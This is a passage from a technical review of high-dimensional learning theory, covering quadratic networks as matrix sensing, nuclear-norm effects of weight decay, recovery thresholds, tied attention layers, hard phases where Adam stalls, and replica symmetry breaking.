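the student's output on example $\mu$ is $\mathrm{Tr}(SX_\mu)$, which is linear in $S$. Each example is therefore one linear measurement of an unknown matrix, a problem known as matrix sensing.

The matrix $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most $p$. If $p\ge d$, the rank limit has no effect, so every symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues corresponds to some $W$. The loss is convex in $S$ but not in $W$.

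Let $S_\star$ be the teacher's matrix, $Q_\star=\mathrm{Tr}(S_\star^2)/d$, $m=\mathrm{Tr}(S_\star S)/d$ and $q=\mathrm{Tr}(S^2)/d$. For Gaussian inputs, the variance of $x^\top Ax$ is $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)$ for any symmetric $A$. The test error, which Erba and colleagues define with a factor of one half and without label noise, is therefore

$$\mathcal E=\frac1d\|S-S_\star\|_F^2=Q_\star-2m+q .$$

This is the formula for the linear student from the first section, and it too is exact at any $d$.

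### What weight decay does to S

The penalty on $W$ becomes $\lambda\|W\|_F^2=\lambda\sqrt{pd}\,\mathrm{Tr}(S)$. Because $S$ has no negative eigenvalues, its trace equals its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Penalizing the nuclear norm acts like an L1 penalty on the eigenvalues, subtracting a fixed amount from each and setting the small ones to zero. An L2 penalty on the entries of $S$ would instead shrink all eigenvalues by the same factor. Ordinary weight decay therefore favours a low-rank $S$, which a narrower network could represent.

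The width affects the matrix problem only through $\tilde\lambda=\lambda\sqrt{p/d}$. A student with $p=10d$ has the same minimum as one with $p=d$ if its $\lambda$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Changing the width at fixed $\lambda$ therefore changes the effective regularization.

### Two equations for the spectrum

The entries of $X_\mu$ are uncorrelated but not independent, since $d$ numbers determine all of them. Erba and colleagues use universality theorems to replace each $X_\mu$ by a symmetric matrix with independent Gaussian entries, which leaves the limiting loss and overlaps unchanged. AMP can then run on $S$ as if it were a vector. The weight update differs from the earlier algorithm's because the nuclear norm couples all the entries of $S$, so AMP has to update the matrix as a whole.

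AMP's estimate before this update behaves like $S_\star+\delta Z$, where $\delta$ is the noise level and $Z$ is a symmetric Gaussian matrix with eigenvalues between $-2$ and $2$. The update is a matrix denoiser. It keeps the eigenvectors, subtracts a threshold from every eigenvalue, and sets negative results to zero. At the fixed point, the spectrum of the trained matrix agrees with that of

$$\big(S_\star+\delta Z-\tilde\lambda\epsilon I\big)_+ ,$$

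where the subscript means that negative eigenvalues become zero and $\epsilon$ is a second unknown that sets the threshold.

Suppose $\delta=0.5$ and the threshold $\tilde\lambda\epsilon$ is 0.8. The noise eigenvalues then lie between $-1$ and $1$, and about 5 percent of them exceed the threshold. If the teacher has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 3, noise raises it to $3+0.5^2/3\approx3.08$, and the threshold reduces it to 2.28. The trained student therefore keeps the teacher's direction, but with an eigenvalue of 2.28 instead of 3, and it also keeps some directions that are pure noise.

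Predicting the spectrum of $S_\star+\delta Z$ requires only the teacher's eigenvalues, because the eigenvectors of $Z$ point in random directions unrelated to the teacher's. The operation that combines the two spectra is the free convolution. It does for large matrices with unrelated eigenvectors what ordinary convolution does for the sum of two independent random numbers. The spectrum of $\delta Z$ is a semicircle of radius $2\delta$. Let $\mu_\delta$ be the free convolution of this semicircle with the teacher's spectrum, and define

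$$J(\delta,b)=\int_b^\infty(x-b)^2\,\mu_\delta(x)\,dx .$$

This is the mean squared eigenvalue after thresholding at $b$, so $q=J(\delta,\tilde\lambda\epsilon)$. The six state-evolution equations reduce to two:

$$4\alpha\delta-\frac\delta\epsilon=\partial_1J(\delta,\tilde\lambda\epsilon),$$

$$Q_\star+\frac\Delta2+2\alpha\delta^2-\frac{\delta^2}{\epsilon}=\big(1-\tilde\lambda\epsilon\,\partial_2\big)J(\delta,\tilde\lambda\epsilon),$$

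where $\partial_1$ and $\partial_2$ are derivatives with respect to the two arguments of $J$. The upper equation comes from the response $V$, and the lower one equates two expressions for the test error. Their solution gives

$$\mathcal E=2\alpha\delta^2-\frac\Delta2 .$$

Equivalently, $\delta^2$ is half the mean squared residual on fresh noisy labels, divided by $2\alpha$, the number of examples per free entry of $S$.

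If there is no penalty and the noise is too weak to make any eigenvalue of $S_\star+\delta Z$ negative, then $J=Q_\star+\delta^2$ and the equations give $\mathcal E=\frac12\Delta/(2\alpha-1)$. Apart from the factor of one half in the definition of the error, this is the ordinary least-squares limit from the comparison section with $2\alpha$ examples per weight.

Solving the equations needs no Monte Carlo sampling. For random teacher weights, a cubic equation gives $\mu_\delta$ at each point, and quadrature gives $J$.

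The result is a theorem for $p\ge d$ and $\lambda>0$, and its proof does not assume replica symmetry. The proof adds a small Frobenius penalty to make the problem strongly convex, applies the state-evolution theorems for denoisers that couple the weights, and then removes the penalty.

### How many examples exact recovery takes

With noiseless labels and $\lambda\to0$, ERM selects the matrix of smallest trace among those that fit all the labels. Above a critical $\alpha$, that matrix is the teacher's. Let $\kappa_\star=p_\star/d<1$, and let $M_k(c)$ be the integral of $x^k$ from $-2$ to $c$ under the semicircle density of radius 2. For a teacher with random weights, the recovery threshold is

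$$\alpha_{\rm rec}=\frac12-\frac{(1-\kappa_\star)^2}{2}\big(M_2(c)-c\,M_1(c)\big),$$

where $c$ solves $M_1(c)-c\,M_0(c)+c/(1-\kappa_\star)=0$. For $\kappa_\star\ge1$ the threshold is $\frac12$. Erba and colleagues derive it by expanding their equations for small $\delta$, and it agrees with earlier results on low-rank matrix recovery.

At $\kappa_\star=0.2$, the value in their experiments, the formula gives 0.256. Other thresholds show how much of this comes from the penalty and how much from the ban on negative eigenvalues:

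| Condition, for $\kappa_\star=0.2$ | $\alpha$ | $n$ at $d=300$ |
|---|---|---|
| As many examples as free parameters in a matrix of rank $0.2d$ | 0.18 | 16,200 |
| The fitting matrix of smallest trace is the teacher's | 0.256 | 23,000 |
| Only one matrix without negative eigenvalues fits | 0.34 | 30,600 |
| Only one symmetric matrix fits | 0.5 | 45,000 |

A linear method with an L2 penalty on $S$ needs $\alpha=0.5$ to reach zero error, however simple the teacher is, because its error falls as $Q_\star(1-2\alpha)$. This is the projection example from the first section with $d^2/2$ weights. The fit cannot be unique below $\alpha=0.25$, because a wide quadratic student can fit even random labels there. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that the fit becomes unique at the parameter count, which is 0.18 in this case.

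For very narrow teachers, the natural measure of data is $n/(p_\star d)$, the number of examples per teacher weight. The noiseless error stays at 1 up to half an example per weight, falls to 0.89 at one and 0.31 at two, and reaches zero at three. None of these values depends on the student's width, even when the student has far more weights than examples. The narrow-teacher limit is inaccurate at moderate teacher widths, and at $\kappa_\star=0.2$ recovery takes only 1.3 examples per teacher weight.

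Label noise makes exact recovery impossible. With weak regularization, the test error then peaks near the interpolation threshold, the largest $\alpha$ at which the student can fit all the noisy labels. Unlike in ordinary kernel methods, this threshold depends on the teacher's spectrum and on the noise.

### Gradient descent against the theorem

For $p\ge d$, an existing theorem on quadratic networks shows that every local minimum of the loss is global. Therefore, even though the loss is not convex in $W$, any training run that converges to a minimum reaches one that the theory describes.

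Erba and colleagues tested this with plain gradient descent at $d=300$ on noiseless labels. They started from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.001, ran 10,000 steps with a step size of 20, and repeated the experiment for 16 draws of the teacher and dataset. On a logarithmic axis, the measured test errors follow the predicted curve even where the error is very small.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check how the loss is scaled. The update rule in the paper's appendix divides the gradient of the penalty by $\sqrt{pd}$ but not the gradient of the data term. A step size of 20 would be far too large if the data term weren't divided too, so the code presumably divides both.

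A second comparison used noisy labels with $\Delta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.02$. L-BFGS trained the network's weights at $d=300$, and the convex solver CVXPY minimized the equivalent loss over $S$ at $d=50$ and $d=100$. Both sets of results lie close to the theoretical curve. The solver does not train a network, so its results test the asymptotic formula separately from the optimization, while the L-BFGS results test both together. Neither comparison includes a numerical value for the remaining gap. The error bars are standard deviations over 16 draws.

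The theorem also predicts the singular values of $W$. An eigenvalue $s$ of $S$ corresponds to a singular value $\sqrt s$ of $W/(pd)^{1/4}$, and every eigenvalue below the threshold gives a singular value of exactly zero. Histograms from 16 L-BFGS runs at $d=400$ match the predicted density. The singular values determine $q$, and the test error then determines $m$, so checking both reveals errors in the two overlaps even if they cancel in the test error.

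### Attention with one large matrix

Boncoraglio and colleagues apply the same reduction to an attention layer. A sequence has $T$ Gaussian tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and the score between tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{x_a^\top S\,x_b-\delta_{ab}\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{\sqrt d},\qquad S=\frac{WW^\top}{\sqrt{pd}},$$

where $W$ is now a $d\times p$ matrix and $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 for $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. A softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights. The attention is "tied" because $W$ produces both queries and keys. The teacher has its own matrix $S_\star$ of rank $p_\star$, with Gaussian noise added to the scores. The student learns to reproduce either the teacher's attention matrix or the sequence that results from applying it to the tokens. In high dimension the two tasks have the same loss, and Adam runs at $d=100$ gave the same errors for both within the error bars.

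The softmax makes the loss non-convex even as a function of $S$, but the order parameters are still scalars. Boncoraglio and colleagues obtain them from the free energy

$$\frac{V\hat q+2m\hat m-q\hat V}{4}+\alpha\,\mathcal M(V,m,q)-\frac{\hat m^2}{4\hat V}\,J(\delta,\theta),$$

where $\delta=\sqrt{\hat q}/\hat m$ is the noise level and $\theta=2\tilde\lambda/\hat m$ is the threshold. This expression has the same structure as the free energy of a single-unit student. The overall factor is one half because $S$ has $d^2/2$ free entries rather than $d^2$, and the function $J$ of the quadratic network replaces the term for the weights. The data term is again an average Moreau envelope:

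$$\mathcal M=\mathbb E\min_h\left\{\sum_{a\le b}\frac{(h_{ab}-z_{ab})^2}{2V}+\sum_{a,b}\big[\sigma(z_\star)_{ab}-\sigma(h)_{ab}\big]^2\right\}.$$

Here $z$ and $z_\star$ are the student's and teacher's scores on a fresh sequence, and $\sigma$ multiplies the diagonal scores by $\sqrt2$, then applies a row-wise softmax. The scores for different pairs of tokens are independent. For each pair, $z$ has variance $q$, $z_\star$ has variance $Q_\star+\Delta/2$, and their covariance is $m$. With two tokens there are three pairs, so the average is over six Gaussian numbers and the minimization is over three, for any $d$ and $p$. This is easy to compute with the Monte Carlo procedure described earlier.

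The trained matrix again has the spectrum of a thresholded noisy teacher, but multiplied by $\hat m/\hat V$, which equals 1 for the quadratic network.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the attention matrix unchanged, so each sequence gives $T(T+1)/2-1$ useful numbers instead of $T(T+1)/2$. For vanishing $\lambda$, the interpolation and recovery thresholds are those of the quadratic network divided by $T(T+1)/2-1$. With two tokens, they are half those of the quadratic network.

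These results have only a proof sketch. Two of its steps are established only for a single token: the replacement of the data by Gaussian matrices, and the argument by Vilucchio and colleagues that the replica formula holds for non-convex losses under the replicon condition. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect both to extend to several tokens but have not proved this.

In this setting, the replicon condition requires the product of two averages to be below 1. One measures how sensitive the fitted scores are to a change in $z$, and the other how sensitive the matrix denoiser is to a change in its input. Boncoraglio and colleagues checked the product numerically and found that it was usually well below 1, but closer to 1 near the interpolation threshold for small $\lambda$. Their solver also performs poorly there, so the check is least reliable in that region.

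### The Adam runs

The main test uses two tokens, a teacher of rank $0.5d$, noise $\Delta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$. Boncoraglio and colleagues trained students with $p/d=0.75$ and $p/d=1$ at $d=100$ and compared the test errors with theory over a range of $\alpha$. They ran several other comparisons with Adam:

| Quantity compared with theory | $d$ | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Test error at two widths | 100 | 64 |
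| Test error and training loss for several $\lambda$ | 100 | 16 |
| Test error when training $W$ or $S$ directly | 100 | 8 |
| Singular values of the trained weights | 200 | 64 |
| Test error for a teacher with power-law eigenvalues | 200 | 8 |

The paper describes the match in test error and training loss as excellent, but shows it only in plots, so the exact size of the gap is unknown. It also doesn't state Adam's learning rate, batch size, number of steps or stopping rule, although the code is public. The number of runs in the main test is uncertain because the figure caption gives 64 and the text gives 32. The agreement supports the prediction that Adam can reach the global minimum of this non-convex loss, but doesn't show how much tuning that took.

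For small $\lambda$, the training loss of the Adam runs falls towards zero below the interpolation threshold, as predicted. The runs also reproduce the test error's lopsided peak, which has no sharp cusp.

The singular values are shown for dataset sizes from $\alpha=0.05$ to $\alpha=40$, or 2,000 to 1.6 million sequences at $d=200$. With little data, most singular values are exactly zero, and the theory predicts both the fraction that are zero and the distribution of the rest. With more data, more of them are nonzero, and at large $\alpha$ the nonzero values split into two groups, one from the teacher and one from noise.

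Boncoraglio and colleagues trained one student through $W$ with weight decay and another directly on the entries of a symmetric $S$ with an L2 penalty, tuning $\lambda$ for each. For a teacher of rank $0.05d$, training through $W$ gave a clearly lower test error at every $\alpha$, both in theory and in the Adam runs. The student trained on $S$ can represent every function the other can, and more, so the advantage of training through $W$ comes from the nuclear-norm penalty and the restriction to matrices without negative eigenvalues.

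### Students narrower than d

The theorem for quadratic networks also holds for $p<d$ if the student is wide enough to represent the thresholded matrix. For example, if thresholding leaves a matrix of rank $0.3d$, a student with $p=0.4d$ can represent it and has the same global minimum as a wider one. The attention claim has the same condition, so Boncoraglio and colleagues can include $p/d=0.75$. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by analysing training over time. In their non-rigorous calculation, gradient flow finds the unrestricted minimum down to a threshold width below $d$, and students narrower than that threshold end at a higher loss.

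Once the limit on the rank matters, the problem is no longer convex in $S$ and the proof fails. Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, propose a replica-symmetric prediction for this case. The denoiser keeps at most the $p$ largest eigenvalues, and the two equations otherwise have the same form. They also apply the equations outside the limit used to derive them, inserting the actual values of $n$, $d$ and $p$.

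The teacher's eigenvalues are proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$ for $i=1,\dots,d$. A narrow student of width $p$ with enough data learns the $p$ largest and misses the rest, which leaves an error proportional to $p^{1-2\gamma}$. For $\gamma=1.25$, doubling the width divides the error by about 2.8. If regularization is weak, further widening eventually lets the student fit noise, so the test error can have a minimum at an intermediate width.

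Girardin and colleagues compared these predictions with L-BFGS at $d=400$ and reported excellent agreement down to a single hidden unit, where the student is outside the extensive-width regime. Their equations also agree with the long-time equations of Martin and colleagues in the limit that both describe. This supports the extension, but there is no proof that it predicts the global minimum.

### Why d near 100 can be enough

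For a linear student, $d=100$ is small. In the projection example with half as many examples as weights, the error varied between datasets by 0.07 around a mean of 0.5. A symmetric matrix with $d=100$ has 5,050 free entries, so the same calculation, with Gaussian measurement matrices and half as many examples as entries, gives a variation of only 0.01. The eigenvalues also repel one another, which spaces them much more evenly than independent random numbers, so averages over the spectrum typically fluctuate by order $1/d$ rather than $1/\sqrt d$.

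The systematic offset does not shrink as quickly. The theory assumes $d^2/2$ free entries, but the true number is $d(d+1)/2$, which is 1 percent more at $d=100$ and 2 percent more at $d=50$. The mean squared eigenvalue of the noise matrix $Z$ is also $1+1/d$ instead of 1. Offsets of about 1 percent are therefore plausible at $d=100$, which is about as large as the variation between datasets. Error bars that show standard deviations, as in the main Adam test, would hide such an offset.

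Some quantities converge more slowly. The largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates by order $d^{-2/3}$, or about 0.05 at $d=100$ for $\delta=1$. This fluctuation matters when a teacher eigenvalue is just separating from the noise, or when only a few eigenvalues pass the threshold. Near the noiseless recovery threshold, where the test error is tiny, shifting the threshold by 1 percent can change the error by a large factor.

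Doubling $d$ at fixed $\alpha$ multiplies the work by sixteen, because one pass over the data takes of order $d^4$ operations when $p$ is proportional to $d$. The convex-solver runs at $d=50$ and $100$ and the L-BFGS runs at $d=300$ come closest to testing how the gap shrinks as $d$ grows, but they change the optimizer along with the dimension. For attention, nobody has yet published measurements at several dimensions with the same $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and Adam settings, so it is unknown whether the remaining gap falls as $1/d$ or levels off at a small nonzero value. Levelling off would suggest an error in the unproved claim.

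## When training settles in a different solution

In most of the comparisons so far, training found the solution with the lowest free energy. But the equations can have several solutions, and training can end in one of the others. Phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements whose signs are unknown, shows how this happens with a single order parameter.

### Four fixed points for one overlap

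Let a teacher with Gaussian weights of unit norm produce noiseless labels $y=|z_\star|$, and consider the Bayes-optimal student, for which $m=q$. The weights $w_\star$ and $-w_\star$ give the same labels, so recovery always means recovery up to a global sign. Before the student sees the label of an example, the teacher's output has mean $\omega$ and variance $1-q$. The label leaves only two candidates, $y$ and $-y$. Averaging over both gives the state-evolution update

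$$q\leftarrow\frac{\alpha\,r(q)}{1-q+\alpha\,r(q)},\qquad r(q)=1-\sqrt{1-q}\int_0^\infty\frac{dt}{\cosh(\pi t/2)\,(1+qt^2)^{3/2}},$$

where $r(q)$ is the average fraction of the variance $1-q$ that one label removes. Solving this numerically gives:

| $\alpha$ | Overlap from a tiny starting value | Overlap of the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.1 | 0.69 | 1 |
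| 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

At $\alpha=1.1$ the update has four fixed points. Zero is unstable because each step multiplies a small overlap by $2\alpha=2.2$, so the overlap grows until it reaches the stable fixed point at 0.69. Perfect recovery, $q=1$, is also stable because each step near it divides $1-q$ by $\alpha$. An unstable fixed point at about 0.95 separates the two stable ones, so only a student whose overlap starts above that value recovers the teacher.

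Physicists call a solution like $q=0.69$ metastable because it is stable under small perturbations even though a better solution exists, much as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point. In ERM, some solutions of the equations instead describe saddles of the training loss, as with identical attention heads beyond the specialization threshold. At a saddle, the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction, so a small perturbation is enough to leave it.

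### Hard phases

For $\alpha>1$ the data determine the teacher. If we knew the sign of every $z_\star$, we would have $n$ linear equations for $d$ weights. When $n>d$, with probability one, these equations have a solution only if the signs are all correct or all reversed. Trying all sign patterns therefore finds the teacher, but takes about $2^{n-1}$ attempts.

AMP is fast, but from an uninformed start it recovers the teacher only above $\alpha\approx1.13$. Between $\alpha=1$ and $1.13$ lies a hard phase, where the best possible error is lower than efficient algorithms are believed to reach. State evolution establishes that AMP fails there, but the failure of other polynomial-time algorithms is a conjecture, usually about a particular class such as message passing or local search.

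Phase retrieval shows why the class of algorithms matters. With noiseless labels, a lattice-reduction algorithm recovers the teacher from $d+1$ examples in polynomial time. It uses the exact linear relation among $d+1$ input vectors of length $d$, and it fails unless the label noise is exponentially small. A hard phase is therefore a reason to expect AMP and gradient-based training to stall, but it doesn't prove that a problem is intractable.

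### A multi-layer perceptron of extensive width

Barbier and colleagues found such a stall in networks with ordinary activations. Their simplest student is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\Big),$$

with $k=\gamma d$ hidden units and $n=\alpha d^2$ examples. The teacher has the same form, with random inner weights $w_i$ and readouts $v_i$. The student is Bayesian and averages its output over the posterior distribution of the weights.

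The activation can be split into polynomials of increasing degree, and the teacher's function splits in the same way. Its linear part has $d$ coefficients, which $n\propto d^2$ examples determine completely. The quadratic part has about $d^2/2$ coefficients, which the student learns gradually. The cubic part has about $d^3/6$, too many to learn one by one, so the student can learn the cubic and higher parts only by recovering the hidden units that generate them all.

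Two kinds of order parameter describe this process. $R_2$ measures the overlap between the quadratic parts of student and teacher, and $Q(v)$ is the overlap between a student unit and the matching teacher unit with readout $v$. With readouts of mean $\bar v$ and mean square 1, the test error without label noise is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}\big(1+\gamma\bar v^2-R_2\big)+g(1)-\mathbb E_v\big[v^2g(Q(v))\big],\qquad g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}x^\ell,$$

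where $\mu_\ell$ is the activation's coefficient at degree $\ell$ in the expansion in Hermite polynomials. The terms with $g$ give the error from the cubic and higher parts.

In one solution, $Q(v)=0$ for all units. The student fits only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function, and the rest acts as noise of variance $g(1)$. Barbier and colleagues call this solution universal because it does not depend on the distribution of the inner weights. In the specialized solution, student units align with individual teacher units and $Q(v)$ is positive. The specialization transition is the value of $\alpha$ above which the best solution has some positive $Q(v)$.

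Units with large readouts affect the labels most, so they specialize first. For ReLU units with $\gamma=0.5$ and little label noise, the specialization transition occurs at $\alpha=0.22$ if all readouts are equal, at 0.12 if they are $\pm1$, and at 0.02 if they are Gaussian. Tanh has no quadratic part, so the error for tanh units stays flat until specialization begins and then drops.

Barbier and colleagues tested both solutions at $d=200$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that uses gradients to propose long moves, follows the specialized solution if it starts at the teacher's weights. A message-passing algorithm with a spectral denoiser follows the universal solution, even at values of $\alpha$ where the specialized one is better. From a random start, HMC quickly reaches the universal error and stays there for a time that grows steeply with $d$.

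The theory is better supported for some activations than for others. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that it is exact for networks with one hidden layer when the activation has no quadratic part. When there is a quadratic part, the derivation replaces a complicated distribution of matrices with a simpler one that has the same second moments. For purely quadratic units and $\gamma$ below about 1, their numerical solution shows specialization where a rigorous result rules it out. The two free energies differ by at most about 1 percent, so numerical error could be the cause. An inaccuracy of this size matters for locating a transition, but much less for distinguishing the universal and specialized solutions deep in the specialized phase.

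### Where Adam stalls

The Adam runs start from random weights and minimize the mean squared error without weight decay. Typical learning rates lie between 0.01 and 0.001, with batches of $n/8$ to $n/4$ examples and up to 300,000 steps. In the three settings below, the teacher's readouts are equal and the student learns its own. The runs in these settings start with a learning rate of 0.01 and use a quarter of the data in each batch. Here $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$ is the error of the universal solution.

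| Student | $\alpha$ | Error at which Adam stalls |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, ReLU | 5 | $2\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$ |
| One hidden layer, tanh | 5 | close to $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$ |
| Two hidden layers, tanh | 4 | close to $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$ |

For the ReLU network, $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$ is about 0.012 and the optimal error is about 0.000011. Adam therefore stalls at roughly 2,000 times the optimal error, although the dataset is more than twenty times the size needed for the transition.

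The factor of two arises because, given the data, the teacher's output on a new input and the output of one posterior sample are independent draws from the same distribution. Their mean squared difference is therefore twice the variance of that distribution. The Bayesian student predicts the mean, so its error equals the variance. Averaging $s$ samples gives an error of $(1+1/s)$ times the variance. This argument is exact for the full posterior, and the HMC runs support its use for the metastable solution too.

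The ReLU student trained with Adam thus performs like one sample from the universal solution. Results from wider students support this analogy. When the teacher has 100 hidden units and the student has 500, Adam reaches $1.2\,\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$, the error predicted for an average of five samples. Barbier and colleagues suggest that the wide student in effect holds five sets of weights and averages them through its readouts. Extra width lowers the plateau towards $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$, but Adam still did not reach the specialized solution.

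The tanh result doesn't fit the analogy, since a single posterior sample would again have an error of $2\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$. Half of that error comes from the teacher's higher-order parts, and half from the sample's own higher-order parts, which are unrelated to the teacher's. The student trained with Adam has an error close to $\varepsilon_{\rm uni}$, so the second contribution is nearly absent and the student must compute an almost linear function. In all these cases the match is empirical, because the equations describe a Bayesian student and nobody has derived from them where unregularized Adam should stop.

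At small $d$, Adam eventually left the plateau and came close to the specialized error when the readouts were fixed to the teacher's and the batch size was tuned for speed. Barbier and colleagues measured how many updates this took and fitted both an exponential and a power law to its growth with $d$. For equal readouts and the lowest error threshold, the exponential fit had a $\chi^2$ of 5.6, against 32.3 for the power law. The exponential also fit better for readouts of $\pm1$, while the results for Gaussian readouts were inconclusive. Learning the readouts instead of fixing them took at least ten times as many updates. The fits cover a limited range of dimensions, so they support but do not establish a hard phase for discrete readouts.

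With two hidden layers, HMC and Adam get stuck at different errors. HMC reaches a partially specialized solution in which the student has recovered part of the first layer but not the second. The theory predicts this solution and its error. Adam stops at the higher error of the universal solution. The reason for the difference is unknown.

### Averaging several runs

A single run can also fail to reach the optimal error even if it doesn't stall at a hard transition. In *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) calculate the optimal error for an attention layer that uses the same matrix for queries and keys. The teacher's matrix is $S_\star=WW^\top/\sqrt{rd}$, where $W$ has $d\times r$ independent Gaussian entries, and the labels are noiseless softmax attention matrices. They measure the squared distance between the estimated and true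 $S$ per dimension, not the test error.

For sequences of $T$ tokens and $\rho=r/d<1$, the optimal error reaches zero at

$$\alpha_{\rm rec}=\frac{2}{T^2+T-2}\left(\rho-\frac{\rho^2}{2}\right),$$

which is 0.1875 for two tokens and $\rho=0.5$. An AMP algorithm attains the optimal error if the equations have only one solution, and its runs at $d=100$ agree with the prediction. The result depends on the softmax. If the label only shows which token has the highest score in each row, the optimal error for two tokens stays positive at every finite $\alpha$ and falls roughly as $1/\alpha$.

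Boncoraglio and colleagues also trained students with Adam on the squared error, without a penalty. The paper's text gives $d=200$ for these runs, but the figure caption gives $d=100$. A single run has a clearly higher error than the optimum. Averaging $WW^\top/\sqrt{rd}$ over runs from several random initializations lowers the error to the optimal curve, within the accuracy of the experiment. Independent posterior samples would behave the same way.

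Yet the error of a single run also seems to vanish at the optimal threshold. Boncoraglio and colleagues note that other studies have found the same in similar models, and that nobody understands why. The comparison with posterior samples explains part of it. Once the data determine $S_\star$, every sample equals $S_\star$, so one sample and the average both have zero error. But the comparison doesn't explain why Adam finds $S_\star$ on a non-convex loss.

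Choosing the fitting matrix with the smallest trace would not be enough, because that rule needs $\alpha\approx0.211$ for this teacher, by the formula in the previous section. The student in the experiment has the same width as the teacher, so its matrix has rank at most $0.5d$, and this limit may account for the difference. The two thresholds are only 13 percent apart, so locating the start of recovery precisely would require runs at several dimensions.

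### When replica symmetry breaks

In the Bayes-optimal setting, replica symmetry holds for the best solution because the teacher is statistically equivalent to one more copy of the student. The stalls above are therefore not caused by a wrong prediction of the optimum. Replica symmetry is not guaranteed for ERM with a non-convex loss, so the predicted minimum can be wrong.

Replica symmetry can fail if the loss has many separated minima of nearly equal depth, and the replicon condition tests for this. Suppose two copies of a single-unit student have outputs $\omega$ that differ slightly on each example. One iteration of the equations multiplies the mean squared difference between the copies by

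$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[(1-\partial_\omega\mathcal P_V)^2\big].$$

Any small difference between the copies shrinks to zero if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When it grows, a single number $q$ can no longer describe the overlaps between copies.

The replica-symmetric prediction can be badly wrong, as it is for a perceptron whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$. If the labels are coin flips, the prediction is that the perceptron can fit up to $n=\frac4\pi d\approx1.27d$ of them, or 1,273 for $d=1{,}000$. But there are only $2^d$ weight vectors, and each fits all $n$ labels with probability $2^{-n}$, so the chance that any of them fits 1,273 labels is at most $2^{-273}$. In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard went beyond the symmetric solution and obtained a capacity of about $0.83d$. Exhaustive searches in small systems suggest a similar value.

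This example also shows that the stability test can miss a wrong solution. For the distribution over all weight vectors that fit the labels, the symmetric solution becomes unstable only at about $1.02d$. Between $0.83d$ and $1.02d$, it is wrong but still passes the test, because small perturbations do not detect a separate solution far away. The theorem of Vilucchio and colleagues does not apply here because the update for a binary weight is a sign function, which has a jump.

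The simplest correction, one-step replica symmetry breaking, sorts the copies into clusters. Two copies in the same cluster have overlap $q_1$, and copies in different clusters have a smaller overlap $q_0$. In the free energy, the data term $\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M_V(y,\omega)$ becomes

$$-\frac{\alpha}{x}\,\mathbb E\ln\mathbb E_\eta\exp\!\Big[-x\,\mathcal M_V\big(y,\;\omega_0+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,\eta\big)\Big].$$

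Here $\omega_0$ is the part of the output that all clusters share, with variance $q_0$, $\eta$ is a standard Gaussian number, and the new parameter $x$ sets how strongly the average favours clusters with low loss. The term for the weights changes in a similar way. Setting $q_1=q_0$ restores the symmetric formula. For a linear student the test error is still $\rho-2m+q_1$, but $m$ and the self-overlap $q_1$ take new values. If this solution is unstable too, the clusters split into smaller clusters. In the limit of infinitely many levels, a function replaces the single overlap $q$.

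The extra equations also make the numerical work harder. The program has to find $q_0$ and $x$ in addition to the other order parameters. The average over $\eta$ is inside a logarithm, so a Monte Carlo estimate is biased unless it uses many draws of $\eta$ for each $\omega_0$.

### Why weak regularization is risky

For a smooth loss, differentiating the condition that defines the proximal map turns the replicon condition into

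$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{V\ell''}{1+V\ell''}\right)^2\right]<1,$$

where $\ell''$ is the curvature of the loss at the fitted output. Strong regularization keeps the response $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V)$ small, and the left-hand side is then small as well. With weak regularization, $V$ grows. On examples where the loss curves downwards, $\ell''$ is negative and the denominator can approach zero.

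Suppose $\alpha=1$ and 5 percent of the examples have $\ell''=-1$. At $V=0.5$ they contribute 0.05 to the left-hand side. At $V=0.9$ each squared fraction is 81, so they contribute 4.05 and violate the condition on their own. Nearby minima of the loss stay separate unless the penalty is strong enough that its added curvature merges them into one.

A failure of replica symmetry is hard to distinguish from poor optimization. When symmetry fails for a single-unit student, the symmetric formula gives only a lower bound on the training loss, so even a perfect optimizer can end above the predicted loss, as a run stuck in a poor local minimum would. Training from many starting points on the same dataset helps to tell them apart. If the best runs reach the predicted loss, the higher losses of the others come from optimization. If the lowest losses agree with one another but stay above the prediction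 as $d$ grows, and the students that reach them have different overlaps, broken symmetry is a plausible cause.

This test could help to explain the remaining mismatch that Duranthon and colleagues found for softmax attention with a weak signal and little regularization.

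## Following training step by step

The six fixed-point equations describe a minimizer of the training loss, so they give no test error for a run that stops early or stalls on the way. Other equations follow the path itself, with the overlaps $m$ and $q$ as functions of time. "Time" has several meanings in this literature:

| Process | One unit of time | What the equations must track |
|---|---|---|
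| AMP | one iteration over the full dataset | the current order parameters |
| Online SGD | $d$ steps, each on a fresh example | the current $m$ and $q$ |
| Gradient descent on a fixed dataset | steps times learning rate | the whole history of the weights |

### Fresh examples at every step

In online SGD, the student uses each example once. For a linear student with squared loss and label noise of variance $\Delta$, one step is

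$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(y-z)\,\frac{x}{\sqrt d}.$$

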